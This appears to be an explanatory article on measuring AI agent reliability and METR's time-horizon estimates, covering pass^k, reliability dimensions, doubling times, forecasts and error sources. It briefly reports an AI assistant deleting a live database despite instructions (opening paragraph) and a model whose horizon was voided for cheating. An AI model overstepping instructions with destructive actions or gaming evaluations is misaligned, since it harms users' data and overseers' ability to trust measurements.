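If the task takes one hour, the check takes ten minutes and a failure causes 80 hours of damage, the agent has to succeed about 99% of the time to break even. Some damage can't be repaired at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from the programming company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. They argue that the required reliability should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful if someone reviews its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

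### From 50% to 80%

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, but how much shorter varies between models and between ways of fitting the curve. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are from METR's original suite, as quoted by tdo. Those for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured by March 2026, are taken or derived from a METR note on the enlarged suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
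|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 |

On METR's usual curve, Opus 4.6 has more than five times GPT-5's 50% horizon but less than three times its 80% horizon. The last row suggests that the curve itself produces much of the difference between these ratios, which makes the newer model look as if it gained length without gaining much reliability.

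METR usually fits a curve with a separate slope for each model, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten that curve considerably. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better.

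Giving every model the same slope avoids this problem. This curve best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, among those METR compared. Nguyen and Fithian found the same advantage on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared slope, though, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, about a fifth, so it adds nothing to a comparison between them. The better predictions suggest that METR's data are too sparse to measure differences in how quickly models lose reliability, but they don't prove that all models lose it at the same rate.

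These figures also test Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard and so implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. GPT-5's ratio is 5.5, so it fails more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. Some of the excess comes from errors in the recorded task lengths. If METR lists a two-hour task as taking 15 minutes, the agent's failures on it lower the apparent success rate on short tasks. With METR's rough correction for such errors and the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, still a ratio of 5.2. Constant hazard fits badly even after both adjustments. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same result.

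The 80% figures also apply only to the kind of task METR uses. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter.

### The missing 99% horizon

Many jobs need far more than 80%, but the curves can't be extended that far with any confidence. Starting from GPT-5's published figures, three of them give these 99% horizons:

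| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, matched to the 50% horizon | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | about 30 seconds |
| Weibull, matched to both horizons | about 14 seconds |

The constant-hazard figure is the least credible because that model overestimates the 80% horizon. The other two models agree exactly on the 50% and 80% horizons, but their figures still differ by a factor of two.

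All three assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. One of METR's alternative curves instead sets a minimum failure rate of 0.5% for even the easiest tasks, a figure inspired by research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. An agent with a minimum failure rate above 1% would have no 99% horizon.

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need additional very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to methodological choices and broken tasks. If faulty scoring rejects every correct answer on two tasks in a hundred, a perfect agent scores only 98%. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar.

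### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how it will do on any one of them. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this record with two simpler patterns that also average 50%, using an assumed 50% success rate for GPT-5 on the tasks with mixed results.

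| Pattern | At least one success in five tries | Success in all five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third varying | 66% | 34% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% |

Retrying is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. With five tries and a perfect way of recognising a correct result, GPT-5 would solve about two-thirds of these tasks, rather than the 97% expected if each try had an independent 50% chance of success. A person who knows from experience which tasks the agent always completes can still trust it with those, but a time horizon doesn't identify them.

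Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It suits programming problems with good tests, because running the tests shows which attempts worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed. This measure suits tasks such as handling refunds, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and the company needs every attempt to succeed.

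Evaluators can estimate both from the same runs. Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly in six of eight runs. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. In 15 of them both runs succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In only one pair did both fail, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. In general, for n runs with c successes,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. Evaluators then average the results over tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that the estimates are valid only if earlier attempts don't change the conditions for later ones. If the first run really issues the refund, the second run faces a different task.

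An agent can succeed far more often on a single try than on every one of several tries. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight tries. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the real figure is higher because tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the average of pᵏ larger than the average of p raised to the power k, where p is the chance of success on a task and k is the number of tries. A large gap between the two is a reason not to treat repeated runs as independent.

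Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o's 25% is therefore its chance of handling one customer's request correctly in all eight attempts. For eight different customers drawn at random, the chance that all would get the right service was 2%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the single-try success rate and reliability by the share of tasks that succeed in every run. To judge whether a change to an agent helps, it counts only the tasks that gain or lose consistent success. If 12 tasks gain it and three lose it, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If nine gain it and six lose it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

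### The Princeton reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, think that repeated success is only one part of reliability. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into 12 measures:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
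| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks five times each. The other 24 airline tasks were left out because they contained errors. To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed parameters, and reworded each task in five ways.

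Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

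Other measures improved more. The stated confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, matched their success rates more closely. But on GAIA, the models got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

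Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The consistency score for outcomes on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose an older agent always completes 20 tasks out of 100 and never completes the others, while a newer one always completes 60 and completes the other 40 in three runs out of five. The average score falls from 1 to 0.62, although the newer agent succeeds every time on three times as many tasks. The consistency score can therefore stay flat while pass^5 rises substantially.

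The finding about wording doesn't have this problem, since it compares an agent's accuracy before and after the wording changes. But the study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another could give different results. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### How many runs it takes to show reliability

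To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator who allows no failures needs 29 successful runs. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. For any rate p, the same test requires ln 0.05 / ln p runs, rounded up.

| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with at most one failure |
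|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An agent's true success rate has to be considerably higher than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would get through 29 runs without a failure only 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would do so 75% of the time.

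A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence of high reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy exercise in 12 of 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 78%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure, at a cost of about $50,000 given the median price of $168 per solution. Even then, the result would apply only to that exercise.

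Supporting a claim about a class of tasks requires testing many different tasks, because repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out the same way. With the pattern of thirds described above, eight runs on one task add about as much to an estimate of the overall success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. So "299 independent runs" means 299 different tasks with one run each. METR's 228 tasks vary widely in length, and there are far too few of them to show 99% reliability at any one length.

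### Testing a claim of fifty steps

If an agent completes 90 out of 100 web purchases in a test, each taking at least fifty dependent actions with nobody stepping in, its true success rate is probably between 83% and 94%. To show a true rate of at least 90%, an agent would have to complete 29 out of 29 different purchases, or at least 45 out of 46. To show at least 99%, it would have to complete 299 out of 299.

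The purchases also have to vary as real ones do. If every request in the test has the same wording and every page loads properly, the result doesn't cover a customer who phrases the request differently or a payment page that times out. To claim that one particular purchase works every time, an evaluator has to repeat that purchase instead, resetting the shop before each run.

Testing single steps instead of whole chains would save little work. A 90% chance of finishing fifty steps requires about 99.8% accuracy per step, or one unrepaired mistake in 475 steps. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 1,422 separate steps without a mistake, almost as many as the 1,450 in 29 complete chains. Testing single steps also assumes that accuracy per step is as high in a long chain as in isolation, which wasn't true in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

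## Measured time horizons from 2019 to late 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, has a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. The best models of late 2026 have horizons of about a working week. The table shows some of the models in between.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
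| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
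| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

The figures with intervals come from METR and, for Opus 4.6, from Cotra. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded METR figures for GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and o1. It also puts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at twice that of GPT-5.2, which makes GPT-5.2's about six hours. For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information.

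METR used the original task suite for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the enlarged suite of January 2026 for the models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and newer tasks for GPT-6 Astra. The figures with intervals for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. Another model has no usable figure because of cheating.

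Horizons hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then rose eightfold in seven months with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That jump may exaggerate the gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty again rises fairly steadily with task length, so this effect can't explain the growth since early 2025.

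### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 21,600, or about 14.4 doublings. Seven years passed between the two models, so the horizon doubled every 5.8 months on average. METR's own estimates also use the models in between. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The result therefore depends on which models and tasks METR includes.

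| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original suite | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | Original suite | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | Original suite | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
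| Up to late 2026 | November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 10 times |

The often-quoted doubling time of seven months comes from METR's first study, which covered models released up to March 2025. The first row adds models from the rest of that year. METR also calculated this long trend with the new suite, using the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. The doubling time was the same, but the points fit a straight line slightly less closely.

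Changing the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, to 131 days. The new estimate is still inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. The choice of tasks therefore matters more than the new estimate's position inside the old interval suggests.

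The starting year also affects the slope. A trend that begins in 2024 is steeper because it starts shortly before the jump to o1, and it rests on fewer models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August, but METR's first figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes.

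Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, all the horizons would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that vary with task length could change the doubling time. For example, if METR's contractors on hard tasks were more skilled than those on easy tasks, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short by comparison, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

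Other measures offer some support for a real acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these areas, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and might have missed one. METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check, so the faster doubling times may not apply to other work.

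### How the January 2026 suite ran out

To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. METR says it based the original horizons mostly on tasks that took contractors eight hours or less. The enlarged suite had more long tasks, but Opus 4.6 could already do many of them. Cotra counts 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

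This explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The agent completed many shorter tasks, which rules out a very short horizon, but only a few failures count against a very long one. Before the March correction, METR's estimate was about 14.5 hours. METR researcher Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that to about 8 or 20 hours.

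Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration with Opus 4.6 could be real or a statistical artifact. Its figure was twice that of a model released two months earlier, and many readers took this as a sign that progress had sped up. But extending the post-2023 trend from Opus 4.5 gives about eight hours for February 2026, well inside the interval.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. An estimated horizon above 16 hours depends heavily on the shape of METR's fitted curve and very little on observed failures.

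Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. An unsuccessful attempt costs as much and adds nothing to the estimate of the task's length.

Evaluators can also use tasks whose scores keep rising as agents improve. Unlike a pass mark, a measure such as speed can still distinguish two agents that can both finish the task. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task derived from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

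### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. It had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought growth might have sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours. She gave a one in five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than about 40.

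By 5 March she considered this much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least once. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

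Cotra also pointed to software projects outside METR's suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (which translates C code into machine instructions) and had moved a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, but the work would have taken a person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications, so they show what agents can do under favourable conditions, not their time horizon on METR's tasks. Epoch AI has a separate benchmark for very long software tasks, called MirrorCode.

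The horizons METR reported in November fall between Cotra's two forecasts. A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of her January range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon on 20 November would grow to about 52 hours by the end of December. Her January median would then be about half that figure, and her March guess about twice it. This is only a rough check, because the new tasks differ from those she had in mind.

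Other forecasts made in early 2026 also predicted slower progress than occurred. Lee calculated in April that models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027 if task length kept doubling every six or seven months.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues with results from a new set of tasks, TH2. The longest TH2 tasks would take a person up to 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with about 30 hours in the previous suite. METR timed people on few of these tasks and estimated the lengths of the others. The update also includes separate tests of judgment, on which models do worse than people.

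According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, includes METR's January estimate of 131 days (4.3 months) but not the older figure of seven months. These figures therefore support the faster growth measured since 2023, but they don't show that growth sped up again in 2026.

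A direct comparison with Opus 4.5 gives a similar result. The time horizon grew by a factor of 7.5, from 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, which is one doubling every 4.1 months.

Errors in the estimated task lengths could change the doubling time considerably. The horizons of older models depend mainly on shorter tasks, many of which METR has timed people doing, while those of the newest models depend on long tasks with estimated lengths. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, the newest horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time over that year would be 6.3 months instead of 4.1. This error would not cancel out as a uniform one does, because it varies with task length.

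METR also combines a model's results on several tests into one score, the METR Capability Index (MCI). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does the same with many benchmarks. An index like this can still compare strong models after one test has become too easy, if others remain difficult. The scores don't have an everyday unit such as hours, so they are better for showing whether progress has sped up than for showing what a model can do.

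Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither index shows a break in its trend in 2026. This surprised METR because OpenAI had just published data that did show one. OpenAI had measured how well 13 base models (models not yet trained to be assistants or agents), going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since the start of 2026, the prediction error, or loss, had been falling roughly four to ten times as fast as in 2022–2025.

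In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for example to reason before answering. Models can improve at this with little change in their prediction error, and both indexes let them use output flexibly. As a possible explanation for why the indexes rose steadily while prediction error did not fall steadily, the researchers proposed that OpenAI's models may have improved at prediction and at using output at different times.

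### What an exponential fit can tell about the next year

If the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 200 hours, the length of TH2's longest tasks, around the end of July 2027. The table shows how much this date depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time until 200 hours | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 5 months | 2,100 hours |
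| 3.6 months | 8 months | 400 hours |
| 4.9 months | 11 months | 220 hours |
| 196 days | 15 months | 145 hours |

The first and third rows use the ends of METR's interval. Their projections after a year differ by a factor of almost ten, from about five working weeks to a full working year. These calculations also treat the starting figure of 40 hours as exact, which it isn't.

METR may not be able to measure these horizons when agents reach them. Its previous task suite became unreliable at about half the length of its longest tasks. If the same happens with TH2, its measurements will become unreliable at about 100 hours, which the 3.6-month trend reaches in spring 2027.

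Extending the January 2026 trends from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon for November 2026 of about 19 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 36 hours with the trend since 2023, and 90 hours with the trend since 2024. The reported horizon of a working week (about 40 hours) is closest to the trend since 2023. But Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours, and even the slowest trend reaches 40 hours from the top of that range, so this one result can't show which trend was right.

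METR chose an exponential curve because, in data up to March 2025, it fitted far better than a straight line, in which the horizon grows by the same amount each year, or a hyperbolic curve, in which growth keeps accelerating. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off. But METR had seen no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would have produced completely different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't be used to predict when growth will slow, and the good exponential fit isn't evidence that growth will never slow.

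A forecast for the next year must also assume that the causes of progress will continue. One cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to Techkoll, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability and almost no change in loss. If some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from giving this training a larger share of computing power, that source of growth will weaken, because the share can't rise indefinitely. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss could speed up growth, though it had not yet accelerated METR's index or Epoch AI's.

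The meaning of the horizon may also change. Cotra argues that longer tasks are usually easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time. Much larger projects may consist mostly of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. The measured horizon could then rise much faster than the current trend.

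Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into parts that need no such understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a project that takes one person a year but divides easily among many would be much shorter than a mathematical problem that occupies one person for a year.

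## Where the time-horizon estimates can go wrong

METR's published margins of error cover only the chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the agent's runs turn out. METR calculates them by resampling the tasks and runs thousands of times, while keeping the human times, the type of curve and the scoring rules fixed. A mistake in any of those three can shift an estimate without widening its margin of error.

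The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, that most of the errors below would leave the estimate within it. Cheating is the exception, because it can change a model's horizon by more than a factor of twenty.

### Errors in the human times

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates a task's length. If one contractor finishes a task in an hour, another finishes in two, and a third gives up after four, METR would record the geometric mean of the two successes, about 85 minutes. But the third attempt suggests that some people need more than four hours. Counting it as exactly four hours would raise the task's length to two hours, an increase of 41%.

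ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 and found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. GPT-5's horizon would rise from 3 hours 34 minutes to roughly four and a half to five and a quarter hours. METR agrees that counting failed attempts would lengthen the estimated task times. But if the third contractor gave up because he didn't know the programming language, his four hours are poor evidence of how long a qualified person needs. The right correction is therefore probably smaller than ErnestScribbler's.

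Many tasks have no usable measurement of how long a person takes to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks, including most of the longest ones.

Random errors in estimates of task length don't simply cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that really take eight hours and two that really take 32. If one estimate in ten is four times too high, one of the eight-hour tasks will be listed as a 32-hour task. One of the three tasks listed at 32 hours would then be much easier than it looks, and an agent that solved it would get credit for too long a horizon.

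To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra random error to the human times and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extended that trend back to zero error. With METR's usual curve, this lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is imprecise, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the effect on 50% horizons was small, because those horizons depend less on the longest tasks.

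METR also treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't account for most of those horizons.

The human times could also all be too long or all be too short. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon of about 5 or 28 hours instead of 12. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

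The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, which suggests that the choice of tasks still contributes most of the random error.

METR's stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. METR's general answer to errors that grow with task length is that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. A twofold error at one end would therefore add or remove one doubling and change the doubling time by about 8%.

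This defence is weaker over short periods. The horizon doubled three times, an eightfold rise, between o1 in December 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A twofold error in the estimated length of the longest tasks would add or remove one doubling. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has also raised the concern that poor estimates for long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

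### Is twice as long always harder by the same amount?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using METR's results for 26 models.

They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. From a grid of right and wrong answers, an examiner can estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. A question is hard if even strong pupils get it wrong, and a pupil is strong if they get hard questions right. In METR's data, the models are the pupils and the tasks are the questions. Nguyen and Fithian's formula is

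ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × d

where p is the chance of success, a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b is a constant that applies to every model. Difficulty has three parts: what the human time predicts, how much the task's family differs from that prediction, and how much the individual task differs from its family. A task can therefore be harder or easier for AI than its length suggests.

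They related human time to difficulty with a spline, a curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, and required only that it never fall as human time rises. If METR's assumption were right, the spline would be a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

Suppose each doubling of human time adds a tenth of a point of difficulty inside the flat region and one point outside it. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is about 3.3 doublings, and so is an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the first falls inside the flat region and the second outside it, the first would require a third of a point more ability and the second 3.3 points. METR's chart shows both as the same upward distance, although in this example the second takes ten times as much improvement.

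A horizon inside the flat region is also hard to locate. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one has nearly a 50% chance of completing the other, and a few extra successes can change its estimated horizon a lot. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Their method also predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight line with the same slope for every model, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from those models, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

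After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the models' abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since neither method uses the models' release dates to estimate their horizons.

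They also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length might flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where the suite they studied ends. If tasks of 40 and 160 hours turned out to be about equally hard, a small improvement in a model could raise its time horizon from a working week to a working month.

### Other curves and a corrected mistake

METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. After METR also corrected for errors in the human times, its usual curve and three of the alternatives each gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement suggests that some of the disagreement between curves comes from inaccurate task lengths.

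The type of curve seems to matter less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one that assumes exponential decay, like Ord's half-life model, on mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on its tasks, its human times and the available attempts.

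Forecasts are more sensitive to the choice of model. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to METR's data, again using item-response theory. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Moss thinks METR's analysis gets the main story right but that its 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR's own alternative analyses changed the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by at most a factor of about two.

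The penalty that made METR's curves too flat until March 2026 was a mistake. Such penalties are a common technique, called regularization, for stopping a fit from following chance variations too closely.

By flattening the curves, the penalty lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly too fast. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the model usually succeeds on them. A flatter curve falls more slowly from those high success rates, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length.

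For Opus 4.6, the correction was about a quarter of a doubling. Time horizons have doubled more than 14 times since GPT-2, so the correction barely changes the long-run trend, but it was larger than many of the differences between new models that attract attention.

### A different set of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) objected that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025.

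If an agent has an even chance of completing each of the 14 tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. On GPT-5's original curve, success rises from 50% to 63% when task length is roughly halved, so an estimate based on those tasks alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two. METR's fit does better because it also uses shorter and longer tasks, but it then relies more on the shape of the curve.

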